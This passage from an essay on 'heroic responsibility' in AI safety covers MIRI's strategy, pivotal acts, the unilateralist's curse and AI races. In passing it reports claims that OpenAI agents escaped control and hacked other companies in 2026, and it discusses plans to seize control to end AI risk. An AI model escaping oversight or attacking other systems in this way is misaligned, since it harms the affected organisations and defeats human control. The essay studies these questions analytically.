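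Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans and asked how each would address the alignment problem. One was to train AIs to be truthful, so that we could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objected that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another plan, called eliciting latent knowledge, was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He thought the second system would probably lose track of the first one's ideas just as they became dangerous. If it did keep up, it would be another very capable AI that somebody had to keep honest. A third plan was to divide AI into narrow services, none of which could threaten anyone. He expected the services to be either too weak to matter or so capable that aligning one of them would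 involve the whole alignment problem.

Soares doubted that the researcher John Wentworth's approach would work, but he did praise it, because success would solve a large part of the problem. Wentworth hopes to show that different minds tend to form the same basic concepts, which might let us find our own concepts inside an AI. Soares said that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred unrelated ideas of that kind, he would start to think the odds were in humanity's favour, even if he doubted each idea.

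Soares's belief in the sharp left turn would lead to nearly all of these verdicts even without the suspicion of 2008 that they seem to put into practice. Anyone who held that belief, even someone lazy or modest, would want to know what each plan did about the sharp left turn. He also says that the problem is only "normally hard" and that hardly anyone is working on it. He forecast "death by problem not assailed", a complaint about where researchers put their effort, and he would presumably accept an easy solution if it addressed the right difficulty. The essays' influence is clearer in his reply to people who say that alignment might turn out to be easy. He agrees that it might, but says that it won't get solved unless somebody sets out to solve it.

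Soares argued mostly with imaginary versions of the researchers and checked few of the dialogues with them, which he admitted was a weakness. Several wrote in to correct him. One researcher who helped write the truthfulness proposal said that he had never offered it as a way around the central difficulties and expected to run into most of them. Wentworth said that he hardly spent any time on what Soares had described. Other readers were glad that someone had engaged with so much of the field at once. A LessWrong discussion, *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, recommends the essay to anyone who works on alignment or at an AI company.

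### Problems that someone can state

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to work on problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, also wants researchers to look for the hardest difficulties. But in his 2022 reply to Soares he added that people should be able to describe those difficulties concretely. Researchers would solve one, learn something general from it, and go on to the next, accepting that there would be others they didn't foresee. He thought they shouldn't become too pessimistic about an approach until they could see fairly exactly where it gets stuck. In his view, Soares and Yudkowsky relied too much on a rough intuition about which part is hard.

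Wentworth objected that putting the problem into concrete terms might itself be the hard part, in which case someone following this advice would fail automatically. Christiano answered that he wanted people to be able to give examples of the difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and change their minds if it didn't appear where they had predicted. He wasn't asking for a formal definition. He said he would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously if Soares had come to it by watching many plausible approaches fail for the same reason. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

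Christiano and Soares therefore agree that researchers should tackle hard problems, but disagree about how clearly anyone can yet identify the hardest one. In 2018 MIRI itself had named Christiano as someone taking a direct approach to the core of alignment. Other researchers whom Soares criticised disputed his premise. Rohin Shah thought a sharp left turn was unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right, and said he understood the worry but not the confidence. If Ngo's estimate is right, it would make sense for the field to devote a good share of its effort to Soares's problem and most of it to others.

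People can also share the essays' sense of urgency without sharing their suspicion of ordinary methods. The EA Forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complains that no elite team is coming to solve the problem and demands an effort that matches its seriousness. But the post is optimistic, and treats alignment as a machine learning problem that scientists can study experimentally as models improve.

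Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. Researchers had spent years improving models' behaviour step by step, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep these agents within bounds. That counts against the view that existing methods had nearly solved the problem. But Christiano's approach, which doesn't depend on that view, requires failures to arrive while people can still learn from them, and these did. In 2022 Soares had told readers not to expect much more advance evidence than they already had.

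In an interview published as Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares said that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once they could succeed there would be no second chance. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit an extractor fan in the laboratory, which helps but doesn't make the potion of immortality work. Nobody has yet seen a system become dangerous in the way he describes, and the incidents can't show whether methods that work on weaker systems would still work on one that did. They do show that learning from failure depends on companies admitting to it. OpenAI did not disclose the hacking until the end of July, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, and the public found out in August that it had been worse than the company first implied.

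Another hope for incremental work is that AIs will do most of it. Shulman argued in 2013 that if ten to fifty people could solve the problem in fifty years, a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in less than a month. (The speedup alone would reduce fifty years to about 15 days.) Wei Dai replied that such AIs would probably be better at technical problems than at the philosophical ones he considered central, and that people would have very little time to check fifty years' worth of work.

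The EA Forum post *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* adds that a tool which speeds up alignment may speed up dangerous AI even more. It also repeats Soares's point that some parts of the research may be very hard to hurry. If a tenth of the fifty years must pass at human speed, because people have to absorb each insight before they can reach the next, the job takes at least five years however fast the AIs do the rest. By late 2025, coding agents could do software tasks that take a person hours. That makes Shulman's assumption about routine technical work more believable, but someone still has to judge whether a proposed solution to alignment is right.

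### A small group behind closed doors

In 2013 Yudkowsky said that the most obvious way for MIRI to succeed was to build a Friendly AI. He thought aiming at anything less would be very dangerous for MIRI, because people who think their duty is to lecture others are unlikely to confront the hardest problems themselves. He would still have considered his life well spent if someone else had used MIRI's work to finish the job.

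MIRI's *2018 Update* describes a slightly more modest goal. The institute wanted to clear up enough fundamental confusion about intelligence and alignment that the eventual builders of AI could understand what they were doing. Soares, who signed the document, compared this to how people came to understand infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he understood it, because later mathematicians had developed better concepts that he could learn. MIRI called this kind of progress "deconfusion". Anna Salamon, who was on MIRI's board, said that without the concept she would find most of its efforts "mostly inane".

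MIRI left outreach and politics to others to take a "straight shot" at the core problems. Since 2017 it had been looking for a new foundation for AI other than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through a huge number of small corrections. It hoped that people could understand and direct a system built on this new foundation from the start. It also decided to keep most of its results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them.

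MIRI's main reason was that a discovery about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to show how large the error in a calculation could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. MIRI thought its work might turn out like either of these and that it would be hard to tell which in advance.

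Researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely when they met privately and agreed beforehand not to share what they discussed. MIRI didn't believe that outsiders were missing much. It considered its work to be at the same stage as Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages and which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for the equations.

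MIRI acknowledged that it would find it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism, and show donors that the work deserved support. It expected to face most of these difficulties in full.

Two years later, Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved on to different experiments. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's approaches than before.

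Because so little of the work was public, outsiders couldn't settle which of Soares's three explanations was right. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, the idea deserves another attempt, but if the theory was wrong, a new researcher with a similar idea could waste years rediscovering that. The benefit of secrecy is equally hard to assess, because outsiders don't know whether the private results would have helped anyone build dangerous AI.

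The plan for a few people to do the work themselves fits the ethos well, but the secrecy probably owes more to circumstances. Yudkowsky had been writing about heroic effort since 2008, but MIRI adopted the secrecy policy only ten years later. It said the policy had become practical because it had more money and other organisations had taken over much of the outreach. Start-up companies often work in secret for similar reasons. The project also shows that people strongly influenced by these essays can give up, since Soares stopped after about three years because progress was too slow for the time he thought was left.

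### One act to end the danger

A team that aligns its own AI does not make other projects' AIs safe. If those projects together have a 5 per cent chance each year of making a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one in twenty years is about 64 per cent. Someone who takes responsibility for humanity's survival, and not just for her own work, has to address that risk too. This is the reasoning behind the pivotal act, a single large action that would end the danger from every other project. Soares and his colleagues also talk about ending the "acute risk period".

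People in the community had long hoped that some group would get far enough ahead of the rest to choose how the arrival of superintelligence would go. In 2013 Wei Dai thought worldwide cooperation was implausible and placed most of his hope in this outcome.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to even forming such intentions, because they can do harm long before anyone acts on them. Other developers and governments have good reason to fear a team that plans to shut them down, and may hurry their own work or refuse to share safety information. The team also has less reason to build the trust that would make the act unnecessary. And it would have to decide by itself whether its AI was safe enough to use, when it had a strong motive to say yes.

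Soares defended the other side in his 2022 essay through an imaginary conversation with Critch. Critch suggests getting the leading developers to agree not to race or cut corners. Soares replies that this stopped being possible in about 2015, and that even if the developers did agree, they would still need a way to use the extra time before someone outside the agreement built a dangerous system. When Critch proposes government regulation, Soares answers that officials can't tell real solutions from bad ones and that building an unsafe AI gets cheaper every year. He supported people trying both approaches, and suggested that they practise on pandemics, since the world had just had a warning about them.

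The invented figures show how much the decision depends on who estimates the risk. If an agreement halves the yearly risk to 2.5 per cent, the chance of disaster over twenty years falls from 64 to 40 per cent. A team that estimates a 30 per cent chance that its pivotal act will go disastrously wrong will conclude that it should act. If the true chance is 50 per cent, everyone would have been better off with the agreement, but the team may never get an outside opinion because the plan only works if few people know about it.

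The appeal of ending the danger once and for all comes from believing that one mistake would be fatal and that many people will soon be able to make it. Heroic responsibility adds the idea that your own group should be the one to act, but someone can want to end the danger without believing that. A treaty that stopped every dangerous project would end the same period of risk without anyone seizing control of events, and MIRI later came to seek one.

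### When hard work no longer seems enough

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked extremely grim and that he could see no way out through hard work alone. He wrote that people could hope for a miracle, meaning some way in which his understanding of the problem was wrong, and prepare to take advantage of it. In 2022 he called this attitude "death with dignity". Soares soon used the same vocabulary, writing that there was dignity in working on any of the real problems, and that it would be undignified for the world to die because antitrust law had prevented AI companies from cooperating.

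Someone who expects to lose can still have good reasons to work. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent saves as many lives on average as raising it from 50 to 51. MIRI also argued that despair was a mistake, and that false hope was too, because a person who adds one comforting assumption after another ends up planning for a world that doesn't exist.

But accepting a dignified defeat sounds rather like taking comfort in having at least tried, which Yudkowsky had told readers in 2008 not to do. Whether the two are the same depends on what a person counts as dignified. Someone who counts only work that improves the odds still has to look for what would win, while someone who counts courage and honesty for their own sake can earn dignity without affecting the outcome.

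In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but the public had pleasantly surprised them. ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, leading scientists had begun to talk about extinction, and senators were asking for estimates of the chance of doom. MIRI still thought its new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other. One staff member publicly disagreed with the change, arguing that the institute was best at research.

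By November 2025 MIRI had drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI can develop without the risk of extinction, war or large-scale misuse. Their team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, says the agreement centres on limiting the scale of AI training and restricting certain research. Soares told Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced chips like nuclear bomb material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop anyone else from going ahead.

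MIRI held to this position through 2026. In May MIRI (2026) said that catastrophe was the most likely result if anyone built a superhuman AI with current methods. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), reports interviews, a fireside chat, a new channel for AI news, and six papers by the governance team. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, Soares told an interviewer in October that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 per cent but didn't think it was inevitable.

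MIRI's pursuit of a treaty differs from the old ethos in two ways. First, a treaty isn't impossible in Yudkowsky's sense, even though Soares said in 2022 that worldwide regulation couldn't be done. People know roughly what a treaty would contain and how inspectors might enforce it, whereas nobody knew how to solve the problem MIRI worked on before. A treaty is improbable because the political will is lacking. Second, MIRI no longer relies on a small group. A treaty needs thousands of diplomats, officials and inspectors to do their jobs properly, which is the role responsibility that Harry had such a low opinion of.

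People can also arrive at the same policy without the Sequences. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti lists the signatories of an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban in September 2026. The change in public opinion and the failure of MIRI's own research are enough to explain why it changed course, but the ethos may explain why it kept going after it had come to expect defeat.

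### Is it really one per cent?

People who work on long shots often say that even a 1 per cent chance of success would make the effort worthwhile. In an EA Forum discussion of heroic responsibility, one participant warned that this attitude leads people to talk themselves into bad bets by claiming that a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance when the real figure is more like one in a million.

Suppose a newcomer is choosing between her own research programme and a job running the office of an established group. She thinks her programme has a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction. The job would raise the group's chance of preventing it by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. On these figures her programme is a hundred times better than the job, but if its real chance is one in a million, it is a hundred times worse.

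She could easily make such a mistake. Perhaps her plan has six steps. She has to find a sound approach and finish the work in time. Then other researchers must confirm that it is right, the leading developers must adopt it, it must work the first time anyone uses it on a dangerous system, and nobody else can build an unsafe system in the meantime. If each step has a one in ten chance, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a one in a million chance. But if she thinks only about the research, which is the part she knows, she counts just the first two steps and gets 1 per cent. In the 2013 thread, a reader made a similar objection to MIRI. He accepted that it would make progress but doubted that this would lead to success before somebody else built an unsafe AI.

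Modesty alone won't correct the error, because even a small chance that her first estimate was right keeps the long shot competitive. If she gives the critics a 99 per cent chance of being right about her programme and herself a 1 per cent chance, the weighted average of the two estimates is still just over one in 10,000, about the same as for the job. She would do better to write down the programme's steps and ask people who know about the later ones to assess them. She should do the same for the job, because her estimate for that may be no more reliable.

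A project with a very small chance of success can still be worth doing. Shulman pointed out that governments and donors had spent over $100 million on tracking asteroids, although the yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is around one in 100 million. World output in 2013 was about $80 trillion, so a one in a million chance of saving a single year's output would have been worth $80 million. Nearly any project passes that test, so a researcher has to compare her programme with the other things she could do about the same danger.

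The speaker whose talk had started the EA Forum discussion thought altruists usually make the opposite mistake. It is hard to work on something that will probably fail, so they give to charities with proven results when lobbying for foreign aid might do much more good. He conceded that AI safety looked like an exception, though he suspected many people chose it because it was interesting and well regarded.

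Yudkowsky refused to argue for MIRI by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous benefit, and said that people could work out the chance of success after they had succeeded. That may help someone keep working, but it gives her no way to find out that she misjudged her chance of success by a factor of 10,000, because she has only one career and will probably fail whichever figure is right.

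## What happens when many people each decide to save the world

A researcher who misjudges an unlikely project's chances mostly wastes years of her own time, but when many people each set out to save the world, their mistakes can also hurt everyone else. In an August 2012 LessWrong discussion of Harry's speech, the user cousin_it objected that if many people took heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values might ruin things for the rest, because destroying is easier than helping.

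Suppose 1,000 people adopt an attitude of heroic responsibility. Of these, 990 each build something of equal value, and the other ten want to tear things down. If each of the ten can undo the work of 99 builders, nothing is left. One person can destroy more than that in an evening by setting fire to a library.

One reader answered that there is no substitute for individual judgment, since a person must use her own judgment to choose a code to follow. That is true, but she can choose the code once, when she is calm, and keep to it when she is angry or frightened. Another reader thought that would-be heroes should put heroic effort into working out what a hero ought to do, because so many have caused suffering for the people they meant to help.

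Determined people with reasonable values can also work against each other. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* gives the example of housing. Some campaigners devote themselves to getting more homes built so that prices fall, while some residents will do whatever it takes to stop the building next door. Both have taken heroic responsibility, and much of their effort cancels out. One commenter still regarded such resolve as a sign of moral strength, whatever it achieved. That may be a fair way to judge a person's character, but it doesn't show whether having more people like this is good for everyone else.

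### Five people who mean well

The trouble can arise even when everyone has the same good values. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which everyone wants what is best for all, and anyone can act without the others' consent. In one of their examples, mid-nineteenth-century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two from England, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, which other landowners could not prevent just by choosing not to introduce rabbits themselves.

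Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so nobody should do it. Each person who could do it estimates its value, and her estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Anyone whose estimate is above zero acts.

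One person acts wrongly only if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Five people avoid the mistake only if all five judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore 58 per cent, and with ten people it is 82 per cent. The risk rises even though nobody is more reckless or less intelligent, because the most optimistic member decides whether the action is taken, and in a larger group her estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

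Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If bidders independently guess what an oil field is worth, the highest bidder wins it and has probably guessed too high. But the money she loses is her own, whereas Austin's neighbours lost their crops because of his decision.

The model implies that good intentions and careful thought aren't enough for newcomers to AI risk. Each of the five could honestly say she had thought it through, judged that the benefits outweighed the harms, and refused to leave the job to someone else.

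### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They suggest several ways to do this. In the five-person example, the chance that the group takes the harmful action depends heavily on how it decides.

| How the five decide | Chance that they act |
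|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it worthwhile goes ahead | 58% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% |

Averaging does best because it uses everything the five know. In practice, they would share their evidence and argue until they agreed. But this takes time, they may not know of each other, they may still disagree after hearing all the same facts, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

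Someone who can't talk to the others can still correct for the curse. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the oil field is probably worth if everybody else thought it was worth less, and lowers her bid. Similarly, a would-be hero can ask how good her plan would look if she were the most optimistic of the people who could carry it out. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, she should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54 when one other person could act, and above 1 when three others could.

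This caution prevents few good actions. If four people each act on any positive estimate, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them will carry out an action worth −1. If they all wait for an estimate above 1, that chance falls to 9 per cent, and an action worth +1 still gets done 94 per cent of the time. But each person needs to know roughly how many others there are, and the others must be careful too. If only one of the four is careful, the chance of the harmful action falls only from 50 to 42 per cent. Few people could do these calculations in a real case anyway, because they wouldn't know how the errors in their estimates were distributed.

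The remaining approach is to defer to the group in what you do, though not in what you believe. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting the tallest person decide would work, since it removes the most optimistic person's advantage, but nobody would accept it. Laws and customs are more acceptable, though they may be biased, and national laws don't help much if any one country can affect the whole world. A vote protects against one person's wild misjudgment, but the group has to settle who may take part. If only those able to act can vote, the result will favour action, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means. Including everyone affected could mean millions of voters.

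Deference has worked at least once in science. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Votes and averages help because people make different mistakes. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of the harmful action would be 16 per cent whether they acted alone, voted or averaged. A unanimous vote among newcomers who had all learned about AI from the same few essays would therefore be weak evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* put the solution as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views, even odd ones, and combine them before doing anything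 important.

### Mavericks who were right

The essay defends unilateral action. It cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews during the Holocaust, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of thinking of anything better, and that adding another would slow down progress of every kind. If a particular plan is dangerous, its opponents should say what the danger is.

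Bostrom and colleagues had raised this objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that he shouldn't, so if he had imagined a vote among his colleagues, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that imagining a vote that included the public might have led him to a different answer. They also suspect that we remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, though they allow that the curse may have done more good than harm in periods when scholars were much too deferential.

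A commenter on the essay offered a better defence of Ellsberg. The model assumes that everyone in the group is judging the common good, but many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that a leak would do harm, just as the shipping line's indifference gave Morel no reason to doubt what he had seen.

Another commenter thought unilateral action is good up to a point but can suddenly become harmful, because some new technologies could do irreversible damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a way to tell when unilateral action is good and when it isn't. He agrees that the curse is real but thinks institutions usually contain it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Most new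 businesses fail, but society gains from having people optimistic enough to start them.

Armstrong expects the curse to do most harm where such protection is missing, as with small chances of an enormous disaster, areas that governments regulate badly, and new technologies. Makers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, had nobody to catch their mistake, so they should have been much more careful. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three categories.

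Most newcomers have less to worry about than this suggests. Someone who wants to test an unusual theory of alignment will probably meet a sceptical supervisor, a funder and some reviewers. If the theory is wrong, she will have wasted a few months. She should be much more hesitant about publishing a method that makes AI more powerful, since nobody can take back the method once it is published.

### A hundred people and one problem

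People who each try to save the world can also get in each other's way without doing anything dangerous. *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk to organisers of effective altruism groups at universities, called for more heroic responsibility. A commenter replied that if 100 people each solved 1 per cent of a problem, they would finish it, but if each tried to solve the whole problem and managed 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent of it would remain. The commenter also had the impression that heroic responsibility leads people to give up useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will solve everything, and to undervalue management and maintenance, which rarely look like ways to save the world.

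The speaker had never heard of anyone leaving a job for that reason. He argued that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility, and that we overlook this harm because it comes from what they didn't do, such as billionaires not giving money to the poor. He thought the choice depends on how well things will go if nobody intervenes, which he was pessimistic about, and on how easy it is to do good without causing harm. He was fairly hopeful about that, as long as people stick to what seems good by common sense and avoid clever justifications for fraud or violence.

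The two advise different people. The commenter agreed that the world would be better if the general public thought more like effective altruists, and was only warning those who already did. A newcomer who has read HPMOR twice and wants to found an organisation is probably one of the people being warned.

### Wei Dai's charge

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, so he left the Manhattan Project.

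Wei Dai thinks something similar has happened with AI. In 2025 he argued on LessWrong that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea that people reached without reading Yudkowsky, is helping to drive several companies to race towards superintelligence. They are imposing it on humanity without consent or political legitimacy, and each can tell itself it is trying to save the world.

Suppose a founder believes that his rivals' AI would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and his own only 10 per cent. If he enters the race with a one in five chance of winning, the overall risk seems to fall from 30 to 26 per cent, and staying out looks irresponsible. But if his entry makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk becomes 31 per cent and he has made things worse. He may also be wrong about his own company, since if five founders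 each believe that theirs is the safest, at least four are mistaken.

Dai also objected that heroic responsibility conflicts with boards, courts and the separation of powers, which exist because people can't easily overcome their biases. He argued that someone who must get the job done whatever happens will ignore a board that stands in the way, and that a community that admires this loses the moral high ground to criticise him. His example was OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that it had lost confidence in his ability to lead, and he returned five days later after employees and investors pressured the board. Dai thought heroic responsibility would seem to allow Altman to fight back, or even oblige him to, if he believed the board was obstructing his mission.

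Several readers defended the idea. One distinguished taking responsibility from seeking power, and thought most people running AI companies were seeking power. He said that someone who feels responsible for a problem will stay with it after it goes out of fashion and turn down money and prestige that don't help, while someone who wants power will change causes when the rewards are elsewhere. He preferred people like James Watt, who changed the world with a better steam engine, or Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov had great power over one decision and very little over anything else, so few people had reason to flatter or manipulate him.

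Dai asked how anyone could tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference would matter if power corrupts most people regardless of their initial motives. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, had himself proposed building an AI to take over the world and make it safe. The reader answered that building AI was not a recognised route to wealth or status at the time. That is a good reason to think Yudkowsky was sincere, but someone sincere can still be the most optimistic of the five.

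Others objected that Dai had misunderstood the concept, since Yudkowsky insists on moral rules even when the stakes are high. A character in one of his later stories has principles that are "not for sale at the price point of failure". Such rules forbid fraud and murder but do much less to prevent a race, because founding a company, hiring researchers and training a larger model are all legal and, individually, respectable. One of these defenders thought it perfectly normal for a founder to resist being fired by honest means.

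A reader also suggested adding a rule against doing things that some significant group would consider very harmful. William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes a stricter rule, that people should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Dai replied that such added rules were untried, while boards and laws had a track record, though an imperfect one. The reader doubted that existing checks made much difference with AI. OpenAI's board supports that doubt, since it had the authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out. The case also supports Dai's view, because a board has little power if the people under it won't accept its decisions.

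Another reply was that bad people won't listen to the warning, so good people have no reason to. The figures for four people partly support this, since one person's caution lowered the danger by only eight percentage points. But that reduction is still worthwhile, and Dai was addressing those who spread the idea, who can choose what to praise.

### What moved the founders?

Dai's charge needs evidence that the attitude affected what the companies did. The best-known evidence is a post by Altman from 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work people can). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

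The Spectator's *The end is nigh* and DT Next's *DoomsdAI* both repeat the remark about OpenAI, but neither adds independent support. Altman may have meant it partly as a tease. Smoking Robot treats it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had all but blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity. Altman, who is building AI, has something to gain from pointing out that his fiercest critic helped him start.

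Even if we take the post at face value, it doesn't mention responsibility. Yudkowsky told his readers that superhuman AI was possible, that it would matter more than anything else, that it might kill everyone, and that they should act. A founder could accept the first two claims and get to work without absorbing the ethos.

DeepMind is a clearer case. DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and The Spectator reports that this led to their first funding. The founders were already trying to build advanced AI when they met Thiel, and HPMOR had only begun to appear that year.

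In a blog post almost nine years after OpenAI began, Altman wrote that its founders had believed AGI was possible and might be the most important technology in history. They wanted to make it broadly beneficial, and they were also "excited to try to make our mark on history". This supports Dai and his critics equally well, because one person can have both the wish to benefit humanity, which sounds like responsibility, and the wish to be remembered, which sounds like ambition. People who explain their motives years later, while running a valuable company, are also unlikely to give the least flattering account. NonZero Newsletter took OpenAI's reported spending on alignment research as a sign that Altman meant what he said about safety.

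A race can also happen without anyone trying to be a hero. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, addresses people who think that companies and powerful countries should race out of plain self-interest. It argues that this view underestimates the risks, exaggerates the benefits to the winner and neglects the alternatives. If many people think self-interest is reason enough to race, we don't need HPMOR to explain why companies compete.

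Silicon Valley had its own version of the hero long before 2015. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, an opinion piece in The Information, a technology news site, praised founders who risk everything to challenge the status quo, and said that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. It blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism for endangering free doctors for everyone. So the piece accused the board of being ready to override other people for the sake of humanity, which is much what Dai feared in Altman.

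There is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced these companies, but little evidence that the idea of heroic responsibility did. A stronger case would need letters or messages, written at the time, in which founders argued that they had to enter the race because nobody else would do it safely, and some sign that they would otherwise have stayed out. Dai's wording allows for the possibility that founders got this attitude elsewhere, since he included equivalents of heroic responsibility that don't come from Yudkowsky. But if founders would have reached the same attitude anyway, discouraging people from spreading the phrase would do little to slow them down.

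### Slowing down together

Two public appeals in 2026 asked AI companies to coordinate their pace instead of each relying on its own judgment. One was a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The other was "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

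Such an agreement has its own version of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same when anyone can block a plan that needs everyone, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Suppose a joint slowdown is really worth +1, and five companies estimate its value with the same errors as before. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one refuses, even if all five care only about the common good. If the agreement could survive one refusal, the chance of failure would drop to 18 per cent.

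Real companies have commercial reasons to refuse as well. ETV Bharat reported that a few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If only willing companies agree to slow down, those that stay out may take the lead, so Amodei's proposal needs governments, which can bind a company that disagrees.

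Joining an effort like this can be an exercise of heroic responsibility. Getting rivals to agree was nobody's job, but someone who wants a safe outcome and sees that no company will achieve it alone has good reason to try. Hermione would be doing the same if she persuaded all the girls to walk the corridors together. In 1974, microbiologists called for a moratorium when each could have decided that their own laboratory was careful enough.

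But coordination also requires abiding by decisions you think are wrong, which Harry refuses to do. A company that joins a slowdown but leaves as soon as it concludes that the world would be safer if it went ahead can still act alone when it is the most optimistic of the five. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a country that wants to take part in a vote but will proceed whatever the result, and they doubt whether the others should let it vote. Neither the letter nor the essay can show which kind of member a company will be, since that will become clear only when keeping to the others' pace requires a sacrifice.

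A newcomer is more likely to face the question as one of Amodei's evaluators. Her job is to test a model and report what she finds. If she takes heroic responsibility for the outcome, she will also check whether anyone has acted on the report, and go to someone senior if no one has. She will not steal the model to prevent its release, because the arrangement works only if companies can trust the evaluators they let in.

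## Burnout: what the accounts and the evidence show

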